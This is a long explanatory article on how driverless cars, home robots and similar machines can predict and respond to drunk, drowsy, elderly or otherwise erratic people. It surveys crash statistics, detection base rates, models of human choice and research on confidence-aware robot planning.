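# How AI Agents Should Respond to Erratic or Impaired People Around Them

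## The people, the settings and the possible responses

Driverless cars, delivery robots, powered wheelchairs and home robots all move among people, and their software has to predict what those people will do next. Most people are fairly predictable most of the time, but some are not, because they are drunk, half asleep, ill, confused, very young or angry. How a machine should respond to them is partly an engineering question, about sensors and braking distances, and partly an ethical one, about when a machine may overrule a person and on what evidence.

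Behaviour is erratic when it departs from what the machine's model of people predicts, whatever the cause. An impaired person has reduced perception, judgement or movement, temporarily or permanently, because of something like alcohol, fatigue, illness or dementia. Either often occurs without the other. For example, a sober cyclist who swerves round a pothole is behaving erratically, while a drunk driver may still hold the lane.

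Suppose a driverless taxi is doing 30 mph on a city street at eleven at night. A man steps off the kerb forty metres ahead, about three seconds away, then stumbles and keeps walking unsteadily towards the car. He may be drunk, have cerebral palsy or have a stone in his shoe, or he may be having a stroke and trying to wave somebody down.

Another example is a woman driving home on a motorway with driver assistance switched on. The car steers and keeps its distance from other vehicles, while she is supposed to watch the road. Her eyelids droop, then close. Because the impaired person is the driver, the car cannot respond just by steering around her.

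Finally, a man with dementia gets up at two in the morning and tells the home robot to unlock the front door. It is his house. He may want some air, or he may be setting off for a job he retired from twenty years ago.

### How many people, and which machines

The man at the door is hypothetical. Drunk pedestrians and drivers who have stopped watching the road are all over the official records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, publishes the main count. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) puts the deaths for 2024 at 11,904, which is 30 percent of everyone who died on American roads that year. The figure for 2023 was 12,382. (A slightly higher number for 2023, 12,429, also circulates. It comes from NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from February, and the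 agency has since revised it.)

The count covers every fatal crash in which at least one driver had 0.08 grams of alcohol or more per decilitre of blood, whether or not alcohol caused the crash. The legal limit is 0.08 in every state except Utah, where it is 0.05. In the report to Congress, NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a causal factor in 94 percent of such crashes. In 68 percent of the deaths, at least one driver had 0.15 or more, nearly double the usual limit.

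Pedestrians can be drunk too. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), 7,080 pedestrians died in 2024, three quarters of them in the dark, and 27 percent of those aged 15 and over had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08. In 1,465 fatal crashes, about a fifth of the total, the pedestrian was over that level and the driver had drunk nothing. Like those sober drivers, a driverless car can still kill a drunk pedestrian.

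Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its driverless service in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides that month in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after they had driven into work zones, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

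Home robots are much further behind. 1X's NEO, the best-known humanoid for the home, sells for about $20,000, but a person wearing a virtual-reality headset operates it remotely, as the Russian magazine Компьютерра reports in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can manage everyday chores. For now, a remote worker who has never met the man asking might well make the decision about the front door.

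### Why people behave oddly

A single crash can have several causes. One night in February 2024, a Honda was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, where the speed limit was 70 mph. A Chevrolet came up behind it and changed lanes sharply to get past. Behind the Chevrolet was a Ford travelling at nearly 75 mph, with its hands-free assistance system steering. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked, and the Ford hit the Honda, killing the Honda's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the Ford's driver had been busy with the car's infotainment screen and that alcohol had impaired the Honda's driver (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

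The Honda's driver is impaired, while the Ford's driver is inattentive. An inattentive driver is still able to drive but is focused on something else. A loud enough noise may bring that driver's attention back, but it does much less for somebody drunk.

The Chevrolet's swerve was the most sensible move on the road, though it would have looked the most erratic to a machine following behind. The driver had a good reason for it that a following car might have been unable to detect. If software had attributed the swerve to drinking and slowed the Ford, it would have been wrong about the cause, but slowing down would still have been the right response.

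Three more causes are immaturity, recklessness and hostility. As an example of immaturity, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a young pedestrian in Santa Monica who came out from behind a tall SUV into the path of a Waymo car. A reckless person is able to behave safely and knows the risk, but takes it anyway. A hostile person means to obstruct or harm the machine or the people in it. Hostility is the only cause for which a more dependable response can make the person's tactic work better, because someone who steps in front of a robotaxi to trap its passenger is counting on the car to stop.

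Several causes can also act at once. A week after the San Antonio crash, another Ford with the same assistance switched on hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both drivers. The NTSB blamed impairment from substance use, disengagement from driving (probably because of a phone), too much trust in the automation, and a speed of 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. For a designer, it is more useful to ask which of these causes a given response would have addressed than which was the real one.

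A machine rarely observes the cause of a person's erratic behaviour. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of traffic modelling, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that an automated vehicle has no direct access to what other road users intend and has to infer it from how they move, the surroundings and the rules of the road. A stumble caused by alcohol can look the same as one caused by a loose paving stone.

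This is somewhat easier with the car's own driver, who sits in front of a camera for the whole trip. But the camera system in the Philadelphia Ford used gaze direction to judge attention, and it could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at an object held up in front of it. The NTSB therefore concluded that the driver could have used her phone without setting off an alert.

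A sensor that measured alcohol directly would avoid the problem for one cause of impairment. NHTSA told Congress that no car in production has a sensor that can detect alcohol at the legal limit without the driver's active cooperation. Most driver-facing cameras are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention and sudden sickness. In Santa Monica, there was no behaviour to interpret because the SUV hid the pedestrian until the last moment.

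### Who the person is to the machine

A car's AI agent should respond differently to a drunk man depending on whether he is in front of the car, in the back seat or behind the wheel.

A bystander does not control or instruct the machine and has never agreed to anything about it. The machine has no authority over bystanders and few ways to influence them. Its objectives also differ from theirs. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, observes that a car shares its passenger's objective but not those of other drivers, who have their own destinations and sometimes get in its way.

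A passenger in a driverless car isn't driving, so the car can slow down, pull over or call somebody without taking control away from them. Waymo (2026) offers accounts for teenagers, so some passengers are minors with no driver to look after them.

An operator is the person who controls or instructs the machine, like the woman asleep on the motorway or somebody steering a powered wheelchair. Any intervention replaces a decision that belongs to the operator. A person cared for, like the man at the door, lives with a machine whose whole purpose is his welfare. He also gives it orders, which can conflict with his welfare. Roles overlap and change quickly. A wheelchair user with dementia is both operator and person cared for, and a passenger who climbs out at a red light becomes a pedestrian.

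Of the 11,904 people who died in drunk-driving crashes in 2024, NHTSA counts 7,247 who were the drunk drivers themselves. Another 1,483 were riding with them, 1,858 were in other vehicles, and 1,316 were outside any vehicle, mostly on foot or on bicycles. A device that kept drunk drivers off the road would therefore mainly save drunk drivers, though about four in ten of the deaths it could prevent would be other people's. The case for such a device is partly paternalistic, since it would interfere with drivers for their own good, but it also rests on protecting others, because nobody can drive drunk in a way that endangers only themselves.

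### What the machine can do

Nearly everything a machine might do about an erratic or impaired person comes under five headings.

- Keep clear: the machine changes only its own motion. It slows, waits, leaves more room or goes round.
- Warn: it signals to the person or to people nearby, with a horn, a chime, a voice or a shaking seat.
- Fetch help: it brings in another human being, such as a remote operator, a relative, an ambulance crew or the police.
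- Take control: it acts in the person's place or blocks what they are doing. It brakes, steers to a stop, refuses to start or keeps the door locked.
- Defer: it does as the person asks, or leaves them to it, perhaps after checking once.

These responses can be ranked only roughly from mild to severe, because a call to the police can harm a confused man much more than a door that stays locked for five minutes. An agent's role also rules out some responses. A car cannot keep clear of its own driver or take control of a pedestrian.

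In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked hard to keep clear of a pedestrian. Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it made contact with the pedestrian. The braking was a partial success, but keeping clear, the mildest response on the list, can come too late.

The options also depend on timing. If a car detects a drunk driver before it has moved, NHTSA thinks that preventing it from moving is probably effective. Intervening is harder once the car is moving, and the agency warns that stopping in the lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences". Those could include deaths like the three in San Antonio and Philadelphia, where all the victims were in vehicles standing still in a live lane. On a fast road at night, stopping can be one of the more dangerous things a car does, even though it feels like the safe default.

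### Evidence, errors and predictions

A machine that sees a man stumble can estimate the probability that he is drunk from how common drunk pedestrians are and how often drunk and sober pedestrians stumble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of pedestrians on this street at this hour are drunk, and that a drunk pedestrian stumbles in 30 percent of crossings and a sober one in 1 percent. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, 100 are drunk and 30 of those stumble, while 9,900 are sober and 99 of those stumble. So 30 of the 129 who stumble are drunk, which means one stumble raises the probability from 1 percent to about 23 percent. Updating a probability on evidence means starting from how common each explanation is and weighting it by how well it predicts what the sensors picked up.

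A second stumble would raise the probability that someone is drunk to about 90 percent if stumbles were independent, but they often aren't. A man with a lasting walking disability may stumble at every other step, so a second stumble adds little evidence that he is drunk. An agent that counts each stumble as new evidence will become more and more certain that he is drunk even when he is sober.

The starting figure of one in a hundred is the base rate, meaning how common impairment is among the people observed, before considering evidence about any individual. A false alarm treats an unimpaired person as impaired, and a miss fails to recognise an impaired one. When impairment is rare, most of the alarms from even an excellent detector are false. Drunk driving, for example, is rare as a share of trips. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million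 episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. That suggests roughly one drunk trip in 1,800, though the two estimates come from different surveys and different years.

A detector that was right 99.9 percent of the time about both drunk and sober drivers would miss about 127,000 drunk trips each year and stop about 227 million sober ones. Nearly two out of every three drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA puts the errors at that accuracy at "millions to tens of millions" a year, but it does not show its calculation, and simple multiplication gives a much higher number. The agency knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9 percent accuracy.

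A designer can do better by using a base rate that fits the circumstances, but the rate has to come from the population the detector will monitor. NHTSA found that 31 percent of drivers in fatal crashes at night in 2024 were impaired, compared with 10 percent during the day. The share among all drivers on the road at night is far smaller, so a detector that started from 31 percent would produce far too many false alarms.

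The other ingredient, how likely a drunk or a sober person is to do a given thing, has to come from a predictive model, which takes a person's situation and gives probabilities for their next actions. Dragan argues that robots need such models because people react to what the robot does, unlike obstacles that merely move. The models she describes give each person a reward, a number for how good that person considers an outcome, and assume that people tend to pick actions with a higher reward, but not always. The robot can't observe what the person wants, so it infers this from their actions, using the same kind of updating as with the stumble.

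A machine's model of a person can be quite wrong and still be useful if the machine keeps correcting for the errors. In one of the experiments Dragan summarises, 234 people recruited online solved route-planning puzzles with a robot partner. The robot assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan perfectly, which people don't. Teams still finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each human move than when it stuck to its original plan.

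The stakes are higher on the road because a robot's plan can depend on the other person's next move. Dragan notes that cars that treat people as obstacles tend to be timid and may never merge onto a highway or may get stuck at a four-way stop. Her group's car, tested with human drivers in a simulator, sometimes planned to merge in front of another driver because its model predicted that the driver would slow down to let it in. This works very well if the driver is awake, but it is dangerous if the driver is asleep and can't slow down.

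## Predicting people who do not act rationally

A driver asleep at the wheel breaks the assumption behind most robots' predictions of people, which is that people tend to do what is good for them. Roboticists usually write that assumption as the Boltzmann model, also called the noisily rational model:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the available actions

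The value is the person's reward for the outcome, and β, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly they favour higher rewards.

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb as a car approaches. Waiting is worth 0 to her, and stepping out is worth −2. At β = 3 the two exponentials are 1 and about 0.0025, so the model gives her a 0.25 percent chance of stepping out. The chance is 12 percent at β = 1 and 45 percent at β = 0.1. At β = 0 it is 50 percent, because the values no longer affect the prediction.

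β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the values, because halving every value and doubling β leaves the predictions unchanged. Its meaning also depends on how often the person chooses in the model. If she chooses every half second, an action with about a 12 percent chance at each choice has about a 53 percent chance of happening at least once in three seconds.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, attribute the model's popularity in robotics to its simplicity. A designer has only one number to set, and a machine can lower it while watching someone whose movements fit the predictions badly. That may be enough for a person who is only slightly inconsistent.

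### Why noise is a poor model of impairment

Lowering β only makes a prediction less certain. With two options, it can never raise the predicted probability of the worse one above 50 percent. But impaired people often make the same mistake reliably. Suppose a drunk man at the kerb thinks the car is much further away than it is, so stepping out seems to him to be worth 1 more than waiting. At β = 3, he will step out 95 percent of the time. His choice is sensible given the distance he perceives, but a car that uses the true distance can't predict this behavior at any β.

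When the list of possible actions is longer, a low β also makes the car allow for things almost nobody does, such as sprinting backwards, while it still underestimates the chance of the step forward the pedestrian is about to take. So the car gives up road space and gets little safety in return.

A better model would change only the parameters that alcohol or tiredness affects, which might include reaction time, attention, how far ahead the person plans, their judgement of speed or their appetite for risk. Experiments suggest that some of these change much more than others.

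### What alcohol, sleep loss and age change

In *A diffusion model decomposition of the effects of alcohol*, van Ravenzwaaij, Dutilh and Wagenmakers (2011) tried to separate the effects of drinking on a simple decision. On three days, eighteen male students drank fruit juice with no vodka, some vodka or a lot, plus mint oil to hide the difference. They then judged whether a cloud of 120 dots, a third of them moving together, was drifting left or right. After the high dose, their blood alcohol, estimated from breath tests, averaged 0.91 grams per litre, slightly above the usual American driving limit.

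The diffusion model treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches one of two thresholds. How quickly it builds up measures how fast the person takes in information, and the distance between the thresholds measures caution. A third parameter covers the time spent on everything else, such as moving a finger. Researchers can estimate all three from reaction times and errors together.

Average reaction time rose from 440 milliseconds on the placebo to 476 on the high dose, and accuracy fell from 96.3 to 94.3 percent. The students took in information more slowly, and the time they spent outside the decision grew by 19 milliseconds, which accounts for just over half of the slowdown. Their caution did not measurably change.

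At 30 mph a car covers about half a metre in those 36 milliseconds, which hardly explains why drunk drivers are so dangerous. But the students were sitting still and watching a screen for something they knew was coming. On a street, much of the problem is noticing the car at all. *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning* summarises alcohol myopia theory as the view that drinking narrows attention to the most salient cues and weakens the processing of everything else. A drunk man running for the last bus may see the bus clearly but miss the car coming towards him.

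*A model of decision making under alcohol intoxication* (McMullin, McCarthy and Davis-Stober, 2021) adds two parameters to a standard choice model. One makes the person's picture of the options noisier, and the other shifts attention between the options' attributes. With both parameters at their sober settings, the model reduces to the standard one. Noise should be part of such a model, but it is a mistake to attribute every effect of drinking to it. *Acute Alcohol Intake Affects Internal Additive Noise and the Perceptual Template* traces the effect of drinking on vision partly to extra noise inside the visual system and partly to a weaker ability to filter out noise from outside.

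The evidence on whether alcohol makes people like risk more is mixed. *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol* found that intoxication left men's aversion to risk unchanged, with some evidence that it increased women's. Intoxicated people were clearly more impatient, wanting more money in return for waiting to be paid. Other laboratory studies have found more risk-taking after drinking. *Deterioration of binocular vision after alcohol intake influences driving performance* found that, in a driving simulator, people with about the usual legal limit of alcohol in their bodies drove faster, wove more and travelled farther in the opposite lane or on the shoulder.

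These results can all be true. A drunk driver may speed because he accepts more danger or because he doesn't notice how fast he is going. Both look the same from the car behind, but they call for different predictions about what he will do when the danger becomes obvious.

Sleep loss mostly produces lapses, in which a person responds far too late or not at all. In *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, typical reaction times rose from 243 to 301 milliseconds and the average number of lapses rose from 0.6 to 7.7, while participants' attitudes to uncertainty and losses did not change. *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance* reports lapses on 33 percent of trials in one task, up from 12 percent. In the sleepy condition, people lapsed with their eyes open on 22 percent of trials, and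 an eyelid sensor would not detect those lapses.

The diffusion model can also account for the lapses of sleep-deprived people. Ratcliff and Van Dongen found in *Diffusion model for one-choice reaction-time tasks* that the rate at which these people took in evidence tracked independent predictions of their alertness. After a night without sleep, the nine drivers in *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers* left their lane at 3.79 times their rested rate, and six of them ended the drive early.

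A drowsy driver usually brakes more or less normally but occasionally does nothing. A low β would instead spread the prediction over gentle braking, hard braking and swerving. When a robot car is about to merge in front of somebody, the chance of no response matters most, so it is worth modelling separately.

Older pedestrians illustrate consistent misjudgement. *Street crossing behavior in younger and older pedestrians* notes that older people decide when to cross mainly by a car's distance rather than its speed, and overestimate their own walking speed. Suppose a woman needs four seconds to cross and sets off whenever the nearest car is at least 60 metres away. At 30 mph, a car 60 metres away takes about 4.5 seconds to reach her, so she gets across. At 50 mph, it takes only 2.7 seconds. A Boltzmann model with the true values would predict that she is more likely to wait for the faster car,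 but she sets off whenever either car is at least 60 metres away.

Applying this rule to every grey-haired pedestrian would be a bad idea, though. *The impact of perceptual complexity on road crossing decisions* found that older adults chose about as safely as younger ones, even with traffic from both directions. But when a fast car or a blocked view left little time to decide, everyone chose less safely, especially older people. Butler, Lord and Fitzpatrick (2016), in *Perceptions of Speed and Risk*, asked 85 people aged 70 or over to cross a simulated road with as little clearance as they considered safe. The car hit nobody when crossing was their only task, but participants left themselves smaller gaps when they also had to gather balls while waiting. Time pressure and distraction seem to matter at least as much as age, and a car can sometimes observe both.

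The evidence on dementia is thinner. The overview *Cognitive-motor interventions based on virtual reality and instrumental activities of daily living* reports that older people with mild cognitive impairment are likely to make risky decisions when crossing streets. It also links Alzheimer's disease to slower walking and delays in setting off. These findings suggest which way to adjust a model, but not by how much.

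| Change in the person | Where it enters the model | What the machine should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reactions | A delay between an event and any change of action | The person holds the same course for longer |
| Lapses | A separate probability of no response | Normal behaviour, then none at all |
| Narrowed attention | Less weight on some parts of the reward, such as distance from cars | Purposeful movement that ignores one danger |
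| Short planning | Fewer future steps in the person's calculation | Crossing the near lane with no gap in the far one |
| Misjudged speed or distance | The person's estimate replaces the true figure | The same mistake, repeatedly |
| Noisy perception | A lower β, or random error in the estimate | Weaving and hesitation |
| Appetite for risk | The way the person weighs odds and losses | Gambles, or excessive caution |

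Several rows can apply to one person, and the machine will rarely have enough data to fit all of them. Most of the richer models that researchers have built cover only one row each.

### People who gamble and people who play safe

Kwon and colleagues address the last row with a risk-aware model based on cumulative prospect theory, an account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. The model keeps the Boltzmann formula but changes its inputs. A gain of R feels like R to the power α, and a loss of size L feels like −λ times L to another power, with both exponents between 0 and 1. Differences between large amounts therefore feel smaller than they are, and if λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains.

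The model also assumes that people distort probabilities. It replaces a probability p with p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With γ at 0.61, a 5 percent chance counts as 13 percent before rescaling, and a 95 percent chance counts as 79 percent. Giving small chances too much weight leads a person both to worry too much about unlikely disasters and to buy lottery tickets.

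In their driving study, 30 people recruited online imagined reaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. Most people stopped in every version of the question, which was the right choice when the light turned red 95 percent of the time but the wrong one when it did so 5 percent of the time.

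Kwon and colleagues scored each model by log KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted split of choices is from the real one. Lower is better. The risk-aware model scored −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3. Their scores did not differ significantly for the 95 percent light, so the risk-aware model's advantage came from the cases where people chose badly.

Part of that gap was inevitable. The risk-aware model has five parameters that the Boltzmann model lacks. Unlike the Boltzmann model, it can also give the worse action a probability above 50 percent, so it was bound to do better when most people picked that action. In a tougher test in the paper's appendix, 17 people played two maze games. The researchers fitted the models to each player's moves in one game and used them to predict the other, and the risk-aware model still did better. Twelve of the 17 passed up a guaranteed 2 points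 for a 5 percent chance of 25. Fifteen of the 17 turned down a better average reward because it came with a 5 percent chance of losing 10, so most players both gambled and played safe.

Another experiment tested whether better predictions improve a robot's performance. A person and a robot arm stacked cups together, and the person could aim for a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 that fell 80 percent of the time. The unstable tower was worth slightly more on average, at 21 points, so the Boltzmann robot predicted that people would build it, but they built the stable one in 75 percent of trials.

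The risk-aware model can predict a preference for the stable tower. If α is 0.5 and the person doesn't distort the odds, a certain 20 points has a subjective value of about 4.5, and a one-in-five chance of 105 points has a subjective value of about 2. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the model gives a 92 percent chance that the person will choose the stable tower. The Boltzmann model can't give that choice more than a 50 percent chance.

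In a laboratory test with ten people, the Boltzmann robot kept reaching for the cup its partner wanted. People finished sooner with the risk-aware robot and slightly preferred working with it, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. Six of the ten had used the robot before, so they were not a random sample of the public.

Nobody in these studies was drunk or exhausted. To use the model for a drunk driver, a designer would need parameters from drunk people, and the alcohol and sleep experiments give only weak reasons to think that the risk parameters change most. The robot also has to know the odds and rewards that the person faces, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge, which is much harder with a stranger at a junction than in the task with cups. Still, the model can represent a mistake that β can't, and it can describe both excessive caution and excessive risk-taking. In a simulated follow-up,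 it also fitted aggressive drivers who accelerated at the light that nearly always turned red.

### People who ignore the machine

Sometimes a person's attitude to risk is beside the point because they haven't seen the robot. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, use a single switch for this, which they call the danger-awareness coefficient. A concerned person has a coefficient of 1, and an unconcerned one, who is either unaware of the robot or unwilling to avoid it, has 0. (The paper writes the coefficient as β, but it is not the rationality coefficient. Here it is c.)

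The robot's model assumes that the person plans several steps ahead and picks the moves with the lowest total cost:

cost = (distance from the goal)² + (effort)² + c × θ₃ × exp(−θ₄ × distance from the robot)

Each term is a weighted sum over the planned steps, and θ₃ and θ₄ set how strong the last term is and how quickly it fades with distance. When c is 0, the last term vanishes and the person walks as if the robot weren't there. This is the extreme case of the narrowed attention described in the table.

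The model then adds randomness. With probability 1 − ω the person makes the best move, and with probability ω they choose at random from all the possible moves. In the tests ω was 0.5 and there were 25 possible moves, so the best move had a probability of 52 percent and each other move had a probability of 2 percent.

The robot uses these numbers to update its belief about c, just as a car would update on a stumble. Suppose it starts out 50 percent sure that the person is unconcerned, and the person makes the move that is best only for someone unconcerned. An unconcerned person is 26 times as likely to make that move, so the robot's belief rises to 96 percent in one step. If both kinds of person would make the same move, the robot learns nothing, so it can find out who is ignoring it only when its presence should affect their route.

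Such a big jump from one move is hard to justify. The robot assumes it knows the person's goal, so a careful pedestrian who was heading for a different door would look unconcerned. A habit like always passing on the left would mislead the robot in the same way that repeated stumbles would.

Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tried the method on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm, which tracked a walking person with a laser scanner and kept the predicted chance of a collision under 5 percent. It distinguished the concerned walker from the unconcerned one and gave the unconcerned one more room. As a result, the sum of its squared distance from its goal at every moment, which reflects both delay and detours, was 62 percent higher. The problem is harder for a car at 30 mph than for this robot, which moved at no more than 0.1 metres per second in each direction and planned only two steps ahead because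 a longer horizon requires much more computation.

In their simulations, when the simulated person stopped planning ahead, the robot's forecast of the person's position grew wider, and both took longer, rougher paths. Giving the robot a longer planning horizon did not make up for the person's lack of planning.

A single switch is crude because it groups together children, people with visual impairments and people who just don't care, even though a blind pedestrian may care a great deal about collisions. It is probably good enough for deciding how much room to leave, since none of them is going to move out of the way, but it would be a poor guide to whether a horn will help.

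### When the model of the person is wrong

All these models describe a person as pursuing some goal, with flaws added by hand. The alternative is to skip the description and let a neural network learn how people behave. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in a simulated driving task.

A robot car is in the middle of three lanes, and trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. Another car, driven by a program that simulates a human driver, is coming up from behind. The robot does best if it merges left in front of that car, which will make room. The explicit model assumes that the driver is maximising a reward made up of things like progress and distance from other cars, so it only has to learn how much each one counts, while the network has to learn everything about how the driver behaves.

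When the explicit model was correct, the robot merged successfully before it had any data about drivers reacting to it, because the model already assumed that drivers avoid collisions. With the network, which was trained on recordings of a robot cruising nearby, the robot let the other car pass. Practice didn't help, because the robot kept letting cars pass and so never collected data on drivers making room. The network matched the explicit model only when the researchers added data from a robot that was already merging well, and it needed about ten times as much data.

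Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways without changing the explicit model. One driver planned one step ahead instead of five, and another had blind spots. A panicking driver drove slowly and stopped whenever a car came within two car lengths behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The explicit model was wrong about all eight, but the network still never outperformed it. The explicit model also usually performed better when the models were trained on the original driver and then tested on the altered ones.

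Much of this apparent success for simple models of people was luck. Short-sighted and panicking drivers went slower, which made merging in front of them easier. The explicit model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, so this error led it to make a merge it would otherwise have rejected, and the merge turned out well in the long run.

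The study scored the robot by its reward, which combines progress and safety, rather than by counting crashes, and none of the simulated drivers was asleep. It is therefore decent evidence that some structure is better than none when data is scarce, but weak evidence that using a wrong model of an impaired person is safe. Swamy and colleagues expect networks to perform better in general once they have enough of the right data.

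### Learned predictors and rare behaviour

Developers now have a lot of data, but very little of it shows impaired people. In behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn driving from recordings, a network is trained to reduce its average error over all the examples, as Rahmani and colleagues explain. If one trip in 1,800 is drunk, roughly what the American estimates suggest, drunk driving has a weight of less than 0.06 percent in that average, so a network could get every drunk driver wrong with little effect on its average error.

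Researchers call this the long-tail problem, and much recent work on trajectory prediction addresses it. *AMD* (2025) points out that datasets don't label rare behaviour, so developers often define the tail as whatever their model predicts badly, and the definition varies from one model to the next.

Models that predict how vehicles will move tend to fail in similar ways. In the examples that *SAIL* (2026) presents, the weaker models often fail to detect the signs of an unusual manoeuvre and predict that the car will keep going forward. When a vehicle brakes hard, they are slow to predict the stop and place it too far down the road. SAIL was designed for such cases and does better on them. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another predictor built for unusual cases. It handles sudden slowing well, but when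 a car unexpectedly reverses on a two-way road, it predicts that the car will go forwards, because cars nearly always do.

Assuming that a car will keep its current speed and direction is about right for a driver who has fallen asleep. A more sophisticated predictor, trained on drivers who respond to each other, might predict that he will brake for a merging car. A predictor that is more accurate on average can therefore be less accurate for people who aren't responding to others.

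Collecting more unusual recordings is of limited help in finding a model's failures, so developers need to look for the failures directly. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026) compared the rare episodes in a large set of street videos with the ones that were hard for its navigation model. Only 24 percent of the hard episodes were rare, and only 14 percent of the rare ones were hard. Encounters with scooters and cyclists, which are common, mainly exposed failures to predict movement and collision risk.

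One remedy is to create the missing examples. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) finds cases that a predictor gets wrong, generates realistic variations on them and trains the predictor on those variations. This halved one measure of extreme errors without hurting accuracy elsewhere. But the variations are based on recorded behaviour, so the method cannot generate variations on a driver having a stroke if the recordings contain no such case.

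*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) uses an approach closer to the alcohol research. Its simulated drivers have a personality, a physical state and a level of attention, all of which distort what they perceive. A language model writes the code for these distortions. The resulting traffic revealed problems in driving software that conventional tests had missed. A drunk driver simulated this way would make consistent mistakes instead of random ones, but somebody would still have to decide how much to distort his view of the road, and a study of eighteen students watching dots provides limited evidence for that decision.

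## Noticing that a person is not behaving as predicted

No designer can list in advance every way a drunk, ill or frightened person might move, so a machine also has to detect when its predictions are failing. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this that takes little computation. It keeps the Boltzmann model but treats β as model confidence, the robot's running estimate of how well its model explains the person it is watching, rather than as a measure of that person's rationality.

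This answers part of the objection to a low β. It still mispredicts the drunk man who misjudges the car's distance, but it can raise the car's estimated chance that he steps out to nearly 50 percent, easily high enough to justify slowing down.

### How the robot updates its confidence

Fisac and colleagues' main example is a small quadcopter crossing a room where a woman is walking. The quadcopter assumes she is taking the shortest route to a known destination. It then repeats the same cycle many times.

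1. It measures how she has just moved.
2. For each of about ten possible values of β, it calculates how probable that movement was.
3. It updates the probability of each value, in the same way as with the stumble.
4. It predicts where she might be at each future moment, giving each value of β a weight equal to its current probability.
5. It plans a route on which the predicted chance of a collision stays below 1 percent at every point.

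The third step uses this formula:

new probability of β = old probability of β × P(movement, given β) ÷ the sum of the same product over all values of β

While she walks straight to her destination, the high values become more probable and the prediction stays narrow. If she walks around a coffee spill that isn't on the robot's map, the low values become more probable and the prediction spreads out, so the robot gives her more room even though it hasn't detected the spill.

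The 1 percent limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole route can be higher. Fisac and colleagues accept this because the robot keeps replanning as its predictions change.

To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. One version of the robot updated β as it went. A second kept β at 0.05, which meant almost no confidence in its model, and a third kept it at 10, which meant almost complete confidence. The researchers measured how close each version came to the walker and how long it took to arrive.

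On an empty floor, with a destination the robot knew, all three versions did about equally well. When walkers had to avoid the coffee spill, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer. The adaptive robot also arrived sooner. In the last layout, people walked to two destinations the robot knew about and then back to their starting point, which it did not know was a destination. All three versions kept similar distances from people, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster than the others.

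It makes sense that the adaptive robot was faster than the low-confidence one, since it makes large detours only when its predictions are failing. The paper does not explain why the low-confidence robot came closer to people, even though low confidence should keep a robot away from them. The comparison also somewhat favored the adaptive robot, because the two fixed confidence values were extremes and one in between might have done nearly as well. Since the walks were recordings, nobody could react to the robot.

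In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) have since tried the method on a real robot that shared a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres with up to five people. Their software creates 8,192 simulated copies of each person, gives each copy a β and a destination drawn from the robot's current beliefs, and moves them all forward at once on a graphics processor. Predicting one person's movements takes about 8 milliseconds.

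The system was too cautious at first, because the areas where it predicted several people might move covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues solved this by assuming that anyone standing still would not move fast. That may be reasonable in a shop, but it is a dangerous assumption about a drunk man at the kerb, who may stand still until he lunges into the road.

They also saw near-misses, which they blame on tracking errors and differences between the model and real people. People often changed course because of the robot, and the model did not account for this. The trial is good evidence that the method runs fast enough on real hardware. It had no robot with fixed confidence for comparison, so it is not good evidence that the method makes anyone safer.

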